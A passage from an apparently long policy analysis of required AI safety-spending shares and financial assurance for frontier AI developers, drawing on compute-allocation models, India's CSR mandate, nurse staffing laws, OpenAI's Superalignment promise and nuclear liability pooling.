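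The harm from raising the share to a third also depends on the formula. In the last column, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50 percent. A higher share can cost more and achieve little, but it raises the risk only under some formulas.

#### Safety work that advances capability

Some safety research also makes models more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and help the model finish longer tasks. If half of the first developer's $2 billion in safety spending also counts toward capability, that spending adds $1 billion to C, and the risk is 0.46 percent instead of 0.41. In the extreme case, the developer only relabels $2 billion of ordinary research as safety work, and the risk stays at 1.25 percent, the same as without the rule.

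Spending more may also do little to speed up safety progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race. In the model, the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they can reduce the danger only by slowing down or pausing. If safety advanced this way, a required safety share would help only by leaving less money for capability research.

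### Safety research over 18 months

The worked example treats each year separately, but safety knowledge accumulates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes this effect. Gan models one lab over 18 months, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The lab starts with the split described earlier, with 5 percent of compute going to safety, and its total compute doubles every six months.

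Danger in the model has two sources. A capable AI in use adds some every month, and training a stronger one adds some with each gain in capability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both from then on. At a 5 percent share, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. A larger share speeds up learning, with falling returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

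Half of the learning continues without dedicated compute, for instance because the lab learns from models in use. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about 21 percent faster, and raising it from 5 to 20 percent makes it 50 percent faster.

The model starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also uses the group's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the chance to 40 percent. He treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. The results follow from these judgements and are not forecasts.

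If the lab moves compute from customers to safety, raising the safety share to 14.8 percent for the whole period, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7 percent, and a 25 percent chance falls to 16.3 percent.

The lab could reduce the risk further by putting more compute into safety early instead of keeping the share constant. If it put 25.8 percent into safety during the first 30 percent of its capability gains and then returned to 5 percent, customers would lose the same total value of service as under the constant share, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 52.1 percent. The best twelve-step schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the chance to 51.0 percent. Knowledge gained early protects the lab through all the later, more dangerous stages. Under a law with one permanent percentage, the lab would get this advantage only if it chose to exceed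 the minimum early on.

#### When safety research works differently

Gan also tests constant shares under other assumptions about safety research. The table compares the original 5 percent share with a 14.5 percent share that takes the extra compute from customers.

| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe with 5% | With 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
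| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Depends partly on the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% |

The same rule leaves a 31 percent chance of catastrophe if safety research is productive and a 97 percent chance if it is not. Yet of the constant safety shares Gan tested, 14.5 percent is the best in all but one of these cases, given the limit on lost services and the assumption that a finished AI frees compute for customers. A regulator could therefore choose a sensible share without knowing how well safety research works, but could not say how safe the result would be.

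The exception is safety research that also advances capability. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute contributes as much to capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The increase from 5 to 14.5 percent then makes capability research only about 2 percent faster, so the chance of catastrophe barely changes. But customers get better models sooner, which partly offsets the service they lose. A regulator who knew this could require more safety compute for the same net loss to customers and reduce the chance of catastrophe by another 5.4 points.

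#### The share or the amount of compute

In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. The lab's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so a 5 percent share is eight times as much compute at the end as at the start, yet the lab learns no more per month. That assumption might be realistic if experiments on larger models need proportionately more compute. It is less plausible for findings from small models that also apply to large ones.

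The level of risk depends heavily on this assumption. The last row of the table relaxes it by letting half of learning grow with the square root of safety compute. At a constant 5 percent share, the lab then learns almost twice as fast by month 18 as at the start, and the chance of catastrophe is 59.2 percent instead of 75. In the baseline, nearly tripling the safety share achieves about the same reduction. Gan does not readjust the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgements again, and doing so would probably narrow the gap.

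The advice to spend early also rests partly on the assumption that safety learning depends only on the share of compute. Under that assumption, a lab learns as much from a percentage point of its compute in month 1 as in month 18, but the earlier point uses far fewer chips that could have served customers. Mainly for this reason, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10 percent a month in the baseline, as long as no limit on either share applies. If safety learning instead grows with the square root of compute, this reason disappears. The ratio still falls in Gan's model, though not necessarily by at least 10 percent a month, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead and improving models make each unit of customer compute more valuable.

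A constant share of 14.5 percent is still the choice after the change, and raising the share to that level now helps by 24 points instead of 17. The assumption affects how a legislature would write the rule. If the speed of learning depends only on the share, a company that doubles its compute must double its safety compute just to keep learning at the same speed. If it also depends on the amount, learning gets faster every month under a constant share, and the law could let the percentage fall somewhat as companies grow.

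Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final capability level. If the danger instead continues at its final monthly rate and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is 99.98 percent with a 5 percent share and 99.25 percent with a 14.5 percent share.

### Why a stress test does not work on a share

In the earlier stress test, losses reduced the example bank's CET1 ratio from 10 to 6 percent, and a large enough loss would have taken it below the minimum. The formula for a safety share does not include losses. The developer with a budget of $10 billion complies because 2 ÷ (2 + 8) is 20 percent. Its share would still be 20 percent if thieves copied its most capable model, or if one of its AI agents broke into a hospital network and caused $30 billion of damage. A regulator would therefore learn nothing from making the scenario more severe, because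 the developer would still comply.

A scenario affects the calculation only if it changes the developer's budget, and even then the share can stay the same. If investors withdraw and the developer halves its research budget to $5 billion, it can cut safety spending from $2 billion to $1 billion and remain at 20 percent, even though the models it has already released may be as dangerous as before. A bank's capital ratio falls after a loss, which lets the supervisor see the problem, but this developer's ratio does not change when its safety funding is halved.

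A regulator could estimate what would happen if safety research proved less effective than expected. In the worked example, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the risk from 0.41 to 0.74 percent. But the regulator needs a risk formula to calculate this, and a law that only fixes a share does not contain one. The regulator also needs a maximum allowed risk to compare with the result, and a law that supplied both the formula and the maximum would be a performance standard.

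### What an honest share guarantees

If a developer reports its spending honestly and the definition of safety spending is clear, a 20 percent share guarantees that a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends at least $2 billion on safety. The minimum rises and falls with the budget, so the share does not guarantee a fixed amount of safety work.

The share also limits other research to $8 billion of the $10 billion budget, but only if the budget stays fixed. A developer that wants to keep spending $10 billion on other research can raise its total budget to $12.5 billion, if it can find the money.

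If the safety work is useless, a fixed safety share would only postpone the risk incurred on the way to any given level of capability. In the worked example, a 20 percent share with q at zero cuts C, the spending on other research, from 10 to 8, which lowers the yearly risk from 1.25 to 1 percent. But the developer then needs 15 months to do the research it would have done in 12, and a risk of 1 percent a year for 15 months adds up to the same 1.25 percent.

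In Gan's compute paper, the benefit of slowing capability research depends on how productive safety research is. At the customer-funded share of 14.8 percent, moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than moving it from customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. But the lab also spends longer at each level, with a capable AI in use throughout. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, the longer exposure matters more, and taking the compute from customers is safer. If the lab learns nothing about safety, moving compute from capability research to safety increases the danger.

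### Requiring a share under uncertainty

A defender of the safety share can accept most of these criticisms and still support it, because waiting for better evidence is also risky. Inspectors can measure the leaks from a chemical plant that leaks every month, but a frontier model might seem safe until it causes a disaster, and by then it would be too late to start the research that could have prevented it.

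Suppose a regulator can't observe q and thinks that 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely. With a budget of $10 billion and no safety spending, the risk in the worked example is 1.25 percent. With a 20 percent safety share, the risk is either 0.41 or 0.74 percent, which averages to 0.57 percent. The regulator doesn't know how safe the developer will be, but has good reason to expect it to be safer than it would be with no safety spending.

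The race strengthens this argument, because one company's voluntary effort may achieve little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence about how well these work in the long run. A binding share would at least set the same minimum for every competitor.

With the same two possible values of q, raising the share further to one third would reduce the average risk to 0.35 percent. But the regulator can rely on that figure only if developers find another $1.3 billion of safety work as useful as the first $2 billion, and the law gives them no reason to look for it.

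## How organisations respond when a rule fixes an input

No AI developer has yet had to meet a compulsory safety share, but governments have fixed inputs in other industries. India requires large companies to spend money on social causes, and California and the Australian state of Queensland require hospitals to meet minimum nurse staffing levels. These rules are useful evidence because researchers could compare organisations that had to change with others that did not.

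### India's 2 percent rule

Since April 2014, large companies in India have had to spend 2 percent of their average profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), or explain why they did not. The rule covers any firm with a yearly profit above 50 million rupees, then about $770,000, as well as firms with high sales or net worth. Spending on education, health, the environment and the arts counts, but ordinary business spending and employee benefits do not. *Beyond disclosure* projected that the rule would affect over 3,000 companies and produce about $2 billion a year in CSR spending.

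Like a safety share, the Indian rule sets a percentage and lets each company choose from a long list of accepted uses.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) uses the accounts of nearly 4,000 listed firms from 2012 to 2015 to compare changes in CSR spending at firms the law covered and firms it did not. Spending rose by about 6 million rupees more at covered firms, or 9 percent of average spending among firms that already reported some. The share of covered firms reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Most firms did not have to disclose this spending before the rule took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from firms that were already spending and only began to report it.

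The data are better for the largest 100 firms, because India's securities regulator made them disclose their CSR spending a year before the rule began. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 firms that were profitable in both years.

| Spending in 2014 | Firms | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
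|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

Total spending rose by about a sixth. But the ten most generous firms, which had provided more than half the money in 2014, cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, offsetting 40 percent of the increase at the other 45 firms. The published version of the study, *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018), reports the same pattern.

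Firms that spend unusually much in one year often spend less in the next, regardless of the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether this explained the changes they saw. The typical firm spent about 1 percent of its profit in 2014, so if firms had just been returning to normal, those between 1 and 2 percent should have cut back. Instead they increased their spending by about 0.4 percentage points. In 2015 a large group of firms also clustered at 2 percent, the figure set in the law, with some rising to it and others falling to it. The cluster is probably the stronger evidence, because firms would not gather at that exact figure by chance. Still, the evidence that firms above 2 percent cut back comes from only ten firms, and the law covered all the largest companies, which leaves no comparison group.

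#### How a floor becomes a target

Dharmapala and Khanna offer several explanations for the cutback, one of which concerns reputation. Suppose a company spends 4 percent of its profit on good causes while its competitors spend nothing, and customers admire it for this. Once the law makes everyone spend 2 percent, the company may need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly as before. If it decides this costs too much, it has little reason to spend more than the required 2 percent.

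Companies may also treat the amount set in law as a guide to how much is enough. In 1993 the US Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million. Some companies that had been paying their chief executives less then raised their salaries to $1 million. Finally, managers who funded safety out of conviction may come to see the spending as one more legal obligation, and meet it as cheaply as they meet the others.

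The same could happen at an AI developer that spends heavily on safety to attract customers or researchers who care about it. Suppose three developers each have a research budget of $10 billion and spend 5, 10 and 30 percent of it on safety, or $4.5 billion in all. A 20 percent floor raises the total to $7 billion if the third developer still spends 30 percent, but only to $6 billion if it cuts its safety spending by a third, to the 20 percent minimum.

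A high floor makes this less likely. If the law required a third, a developer spending 6 percent, which is Anthropic's estimate of its own share, would have nothing to cut, but it would have a much stronger reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. A legislature choosing the percentage has to weigh these two problems against each other and needs to know what each company already spends.

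#### Where the money came from

Covered firms became less likely to advertise than firms the law did not cover. Advertising and charity can both improve a company's reputation, so some firms may have paid for one by giving up the other, much as a developer might pay for safety research by cutting back on monitoring. (Among smaller firms the estimate was similar but not statistically significant.)

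Investors do not seem to have expected much benefit from the spending. When news of the plan broke in August 2010, the shares of firms just above the profit threshold fell by about 3 percent relative to those of firms just below it, though the estimate is only marginally significant. If it is right, investors expected the rule to cost these firms at least as much as the required spending, and a firm would have good reason to spend no more than the law requires.

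Of 53 large firms with usable reports, about a third spent the full 2 percent. Nearly all the rest explained why they had not, typically saying that the rule was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time. American health insurers face a stricter spending ratio, because they must refund customers if they spend less than 80 or 85 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality.

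Dharmapala and Khanna measured how much firms spent, but not whether the spending improved schools or clinics. Hospitals offer better evidence on results because they record what happens to their patients.

### Minimum nurse staffing

#### California

In 1999, California passed a law limiting the number of patients per hospital nurse. From 2004, a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward could have at most six patients, and from 2005 at most five. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) divided 294 hospitals into four groups by their staffing before the law. Its main measure was "failure to rescue", the proportion of patients who die after developing a complication in hospital, such as pneumonia, sepsis or cardiac arrest. Staff who notice a complication early can often save the patient.

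| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Patients per nurse, 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The law clearly changed staffing. At the hospitals with the fewest nurses, the number of patients per nurse fell by a third. Failure to rescue fell by 2.2 percentage points at those hospitals, but it fell by 3.3 points at the hospitals where staffing hardly changed. Cook and colleagues used how far each hospital was from the required ratio in 2000 to isolate the staffing changes that the law caused. They found no significant effect on failure to rescue, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

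Two simpler studies would have made the law look successful. A researcher who looked only at the 53 worst-staffed hospitals before and after the law might have credited it with the whole 2.2-point improvement. A comparison of hospitals in a single year would have shown that those with more nurses lost fewer patients. Cook and colleagues suspect that such hospitals often also have better equipment and management, which a staffing law does not provide. Comparing AI developers by their safety shares could mislead in the same way. If the developers that spend most on safety have the fewest accidents, that may be because careful companies do many things well, and forcing a careless company to spend as much might achieve little.

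Cook and colleagues had planned to use a second measure, bedsores, which nurses prevent by moving patients who cannot move themselves. Reported bedsores rose over the period at the hospitals with the most nurses, probably because attentive nurses recorded more of them, including sores that patients already had when they arrived. Cook and colleagues did not take the analysis further. An AI developer that hires more testers may likewise report more dangerous behaviour than a rival that does little testing.

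In a later study that followed California's hospitals for longer, *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, Raja (2023) estimates that the law added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day at hospitals that had been below the required ratio. Nursing unions had feared that hospitals would dismiss other staff and give their work to nurses, but Raja found little of this. The hospitals instead relied more on younger nurses and on nurses with a lower licence, and they cut an average of 16 beds each, or 14 percent, most likely from spare capacity.

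At these hospitals, heart attack patients went home about 5 percent sooner. They were no more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that they recovered faster rather than being discharged too early. Deaths in hospital did not change. The reduction in length of stay grew from 2.6 percent in the first year, when it was not statistically significant, to 6.9 percent after three years. Raja thinks the new nurses needed time to gain experience, and that earlier studies, whose data ended in 2006, stopped too soon to find the benefit.

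#### Queensland

Queensland introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. According to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*, the rule required one nurse for every four patients on day shifts. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients but did not have to meet the ratio. It used the records of about 489,000 patients, some from before the rule and some from two years after.

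The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11 percent at the hospitals with the ratio and rose by 7 percent at the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions within a week increased by 6 percent at the comparison hospitals and did not change at the hospitals with the ratio. Stays became shorter in both groups, but by about 5 percent more at the hospitals with the ratio. McHugh and colleagues calculate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

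Extra nurses may not explain the whole improvement in mortality. McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds of death by 7 percent. At that rate, the full gap between the two groups of hospitals would require about 2.5 fewer patients per nurse. The actual change was probably smaller, since more than half of the hospitals with reliable staffing figures still had over 4.5 patients per nurse after the rule. Either each nurse made more difference than estimated (their data are consistent with a reduction of up to 14 percent), or something else improved at the hospitals with the ratio.

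#### Why the results differ

Starting staffing levels do not easily explain why Queensland reported fewer deaths and California did not. An extra nurse should help most where nurses are scarcest, and California's worst-staffed hospitals began with seven patients per nurse, so California should have gained more. But Cook and colleagues calculated staffing from hospitals' reports of the hours nurses worked, while McHugh and colleagues asked the nurses, so a ratio of 5 may not mean the same in both studies.

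The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Cook and colleagues compared California's hospitals with one another, and many hospitals that already met the limit also added nurses, which makes any effect of the law harder to see. That can't be the whole explanation, because failure to rescue fell just as much at the 51 hospitals that added none. In Queensland, part of the apparent benefit comes from the comparison hospitals getting slightly worse. The government did not choose the hospitals for the ratio at random, so results in the two groups might have diverged without it. *Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* (2010) compared California with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but it used data from 2006, after the law had taken effect, so it cannot separate the law's effect from older differences between the states.

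The studies also counted different deaths. Failure to rescue counts deaths only among patients with certain complications, while McHugh and colleagues counted every death within 30 days among general-ward patients, including deaths after discharge. Raja counted heart attack patients who died in hospital. Many of those deaths probably occurred in intensive care, where California had required minimum staffing since the 1970s, so the new law was unlikely to have prevented them.

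Raja's results for California and those from Queensland both show hospital stays about 5 percent shorter. The results differ mainly on deaths. Together, the studies show that a staffing rule can put more nurses on the wards and that patients probably recover faster as a result, but they don't establish how many lives the rule saves.

### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the company's 2023 compute over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited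 by Goldman (2024). A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received what it was promised. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

After the 2024 reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". An auditor enforcing a required share of spending on safety would have to decide whether safety-adjacent projects count.

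Kahn's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the team, and the promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it could have given the team 20 units for all four years, or none for two years and 40 for the next two, and averaged 20 percent either way. In May 2024 the company could still have said that most of the compute was to come. Dissolving the team made that defence much weaker, but nobody outside the company had the records to test it.

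A promise that outsiders could check would need a stated base, a schedule and regular figures on how much compute the team used, but it might not need large fines. An Indian company that neither spent its 2 percent nor explained why risked a fine of only about $150 for the first day and $15 for each further day, yet spending rose. California's law originally carried no set fines, but Raja found that only seven of 212 hospitals were below the required ratio on average in 2006. Both places imposed a legal duty, and outsiders could learn of a shortfall because Indian firms had to publish their spending and nurses could report an understaffed ward to the state. OpenAI's researchers could complain to the managers who were refusing them the compute, or talk to reporters.

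### From nursing to safety research

Nurses work by known methods. A nurse who checks a patient's temperature and breathing can recognise the early signs of sepsis and call a doctor, and a second nurse can do the same for other patients. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* examined more than 600,000 admissions in England and found that each day early in a patient's stay with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average was associated with an 8 percent higher risk of death. Even though nursing is well understood, researchers disagree about how many deaths a staffing rule prevents.

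Some AI safety work is similar. Developers already know how to run established tests for dangerous capabilities, monitor deployed models for signs of misuse, and protect models from theft. More staff can test more models or review more alerts. For these tasks, a minimum for staff or computing power could work much as staffing minimums do in hospitals.

Much safety research looks for methods that nobody has yet. The Superalignment team, for example, wanted to learn how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. A hundred more researchers might solve that problem in a year, or they might spend ten years on approaches that fail. A required share can pay for more attempts, but its effect on safety depends on which projects the company chooses. Supporters of a share can reply that governments fund medical research on the same terms, and that one success may justify many failures.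 That is a good argument for funding a wide range of projects, but it is less persuasive when the company choosing them mainly wants to comply with a rule, because it may prefer cheap projects or ones that also improve its products.

AI developers would also need people to do the work that a safety share required. California's hospitals had more than four years between the law's passage and its first deadline. Between 2000 and 2007 the state gained 26 nursing programmes, and enrolment rose by around a quarter. Even so, Raja's results suggest that the benefits grew as new nurses gained experience. An AI developer that had to triple its safety research within a year would have to compete for the few experienced researchers, hire beginners or relabel work it was already doing. Raising the required share in steps would give universities and companies time to train more people.

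Researchers would find it harder to evaluate a safety share than a staffing rule. Queensland had 28 hospitals for comparison and thousands of deaths to count. A law for frontier developers would cover nearly all of the few that exist, and the disasters it aims to prevent may never have happened. Researchers could still study its effect on spending if developers had to publish comparable figures before the minimum took effect. India's securities regulator required the largest firms to do this only one year before the country's spending minimum began, and without that year of data nobody would have known that the most generous firms cut back.

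## Loss-absorbing requirements for AI developers

A safety share pays for work that may prevent an accident, but it leaves no money for victims if one happens anyway. Bank capital absorbs losses and gives owners a reason to avoid them. A law could seek both effects by requiring AI developers to have financial assurance, which is proof that a firm can pay for harm it causes from its own assets, insurance, a bond or a fund. American drivers and nuclear plant operators already need it.

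### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a firm has assets of 10 and a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does 100 of harm. A precaution that removes the danger costs 0.3 a year and is worth taking, because it prevents an expected harm of 1 a year. But a court cannot collect more than the firm's 10, so accidents cost the firm only 0.1 a year on average. The firm therefore declines the precaution, because it would spend 0.3 to save 0.1.

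Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of only $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build the plant even when society would be better off without it. A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. For the firm with assets of 10, full coverage would cost about 1 a year, ten times what accidents cost it without insurance.

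The problem is milder where a firm pays only if it was negligent. Suppose the firm expects to pay 0.1 in damages without the precaution, which costs 0.08 and halves the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes, the precaution saves the firm only 0.05, so the firm doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the full 0.1 and the firm takes it. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows what proper care is, and there is hardly any case law on catastrophic AI accidents to guide it.

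### Equity, insurance and bonds

Now suppose the law requires the same firm to be able to pay 40. If its owners would bear the whole 40, accidents would cost them 0.4 a year on average, so they spend 0.3 on the original precaution. The result can differ if an insurer provides part of the 40.

| Requirement | What the precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
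| None | 0.1 | No | 10 |
| Equity or a bond of 40 | 0.4 | Yes | 40 |
| Own 10 plus insurance of 30, insurer can check the precaution | 0.4 | Yes | 40 |
| Own 10 plus insurance of 30, insurer cannot check it | 0.1 | No | 40 |
| Insurance of 100, insurer cannot check the precaution | 0 | No | 100 |

(The table ignores the small amount by which premiums reduce the firm's assets.)

Minimum equity is the closest to a bank's capital requirement. The owners put in another 30, which the firm can use in its business. But some firms can't raise the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who could easily pay for the expected losses. For this reason, he finds that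 the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. In his model, which concerns individuals with fixed wealth, the requirement keeps the poorest out but makes nobody more careful. A company's owners can add money and then have more to lose, so the case for the rule is stronger for companies. In AI, though, a high minimum could leave only a few very large companies in the field.

Compulsory insurance lets smaller firms take part, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. If it can, it charges 0.3 for cover of 30 when the firm doesn't take the precaution and almost nothing when it does. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and taking the precaution saves the firm only its own expected loss of 0.1. Insurance for the full 100 is then worse, because the firm has nothing at stake. Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking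 equipment than behaviour. For example, they can confirm that a utility has installed a safety device, but can't easily tell how well it trains its operators. An AI developer's insurer could likewise inspect the locks on a data centre more easily than it could tell whether managers take a worrying test result seriously.

A bond is money that a firm hands to a third party, who pays victims if the firm causes harm. The money is available even if the firm fails, but the firm cannot use it in the meantime, as it could use capital. A developer competing to buy chips would find this expensive. With a catastrophe bond, by contrast, investors lend money, usually to an insurer, and lose some or all of it if a defined event happens. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, think that AI incidents affecting a whole society may create a market for such bonds. They also warn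 that the defined event may not match the damage. For instance, a bond that pays only if a service is down for 12 hours pays nothing for an 11-hour outage, however costly.

### The American nuclear pool

American nuclear plants have had compulsory cover since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The law guarantees money for the public after an accident and in return limits what the industry must pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of cover that would pay for an accident at one reactor.

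| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would share the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. They don't pay this money into a fund beforehand. After an accident, they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. Both limits have risen since 2004, when insurance covered $300 million per site and owners owed up to $95.8 million per plant, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report from Congress's audit office, the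 GAO.

The system paid out quickly after its largest test, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the site's insurance. No American accident has yet drawn on the industry pool.

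Damages from a disaster on the scale of Fukushima would exceed the limit. That accident involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. Congress would then decide whether to provide more, and the law specifies no source for the money. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares plants part of the cost of the worst accidents. In effect, the law makes every plant judgment-proof above the limit. Supporters answer that victims can rely on the money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Most plant owners probably could not pay $90 billion anyway, so the limit may cost victims less than it appears to.

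The pool is better at compensating victims than at deterring a careless owner. If an accident used up the site insurance and the $15 billion pool, the owner of the reactor that caused it would lose the reactor and pay $158 million, which is about 1 percent of the damage and the same amount the owner of every other reactor would pay. Owners therefore have good reason to watch one another. Trout says they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and report on them. A plant must belong to the institute to buy cover for its own property from the industry's mutual insurer, which takes the inspections into account when setting premiums. He considers this an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, but the system also relies on a government regulator that can revoke a licence.

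An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers together had to promise $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion and so have a strong interest in the others' safety. But a pool that collects its money after an accident needs members that still have an income. After Fukushima, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years. If governments responded to an AI disaster by shutting down similar models everywhere, the other four developers might be unable to pay the victims.

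### Why a high market value is not a buffer

Using figures for 2025, Trout concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay a claim of $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that a company can insure commercially. It may therefore seem unnecessary to make the largest AI companies prove that they can pay. Many startups could not pay such a claim, he concludes, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic.

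Valuations have since risen. Trout put Anthropic's at about $60 billion. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams puts it at nearly $2 trillion, citing press reports about the company's planned public offering. A $20 billion claim would be about 1 percent of that.

Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation is what investors think its future profits are worth, not money it can spend. To pay victims, the company would have to sell new shares or borrow after the accident, when investors might expect much smaller profits. A high valuation is therefore good security only if the accident leaves the business largely intact. Suppose the claims come to $40 billion. If investors think the business is worth half as much as before, the company can raise the money by selling about 4 percent of itself. But if regulators shut down its models and customers leave, the value might fall by 99 percent to $20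 billion, which is half of what the company owes.

A closer equivalent to bank capital would be the cash and other assets a developer could still sell after an accident, minus its debts. Anthropic's share sale may bring in more than $100 billion, which would be a buffer until the company spent it. The draft prospectus reportedly shows at least $518 billion in computing commitments over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which the company can't cancel. Those it can't cancel average roughly $41 billion a year, regardless of its income.

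Suppose a developer fails with saleable assets of 60 and owes 40 to suppliers and 100 to accident victims. If all of them have equal rights, each gets 43 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive 43. A legislature could rank victims ahead of suppliers and lenders, in which case the victims would receive all 60.

The valuation serves part of the purpose of bank capital by giving the owners a lot to lose. If the shares of the firm with assets of 10 were worth 50 and an accident would wipe them out, the owners would expect to lose 0.5 a year and would want the precaution, though victims would still get only 10. But delay can also lower a frontier developer's value, so shareholders who want the company to avoid a disaster may also want it to release the next model on time. Anthropic's prospectus reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying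 at the frontier.

### Would insurance make developers safer?

Liability insurance makes firms less cautious, because somebody else pays. It reduces accidents overall only if the insurer more than offsets this effect by charging careful firms less, leaving part of each loss with the firm, inspecting it or paying for safety research. Trout finds that insurers are most likely to do so when accidents are rare and large and hurt outsiders rather than customers, who already punish a company whose product fails them. He also favours an insurer that specialises in one industry, especially a mutual, which its policyholders own. An insurer with many competitors gains less from safety research, because rivals can offer lower premiums to the firms that the research made safer.

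Under a negligence rule, a firm can avoid paying for an accident by following normal industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that practice to stay undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for an accident whatever the normal practice is.

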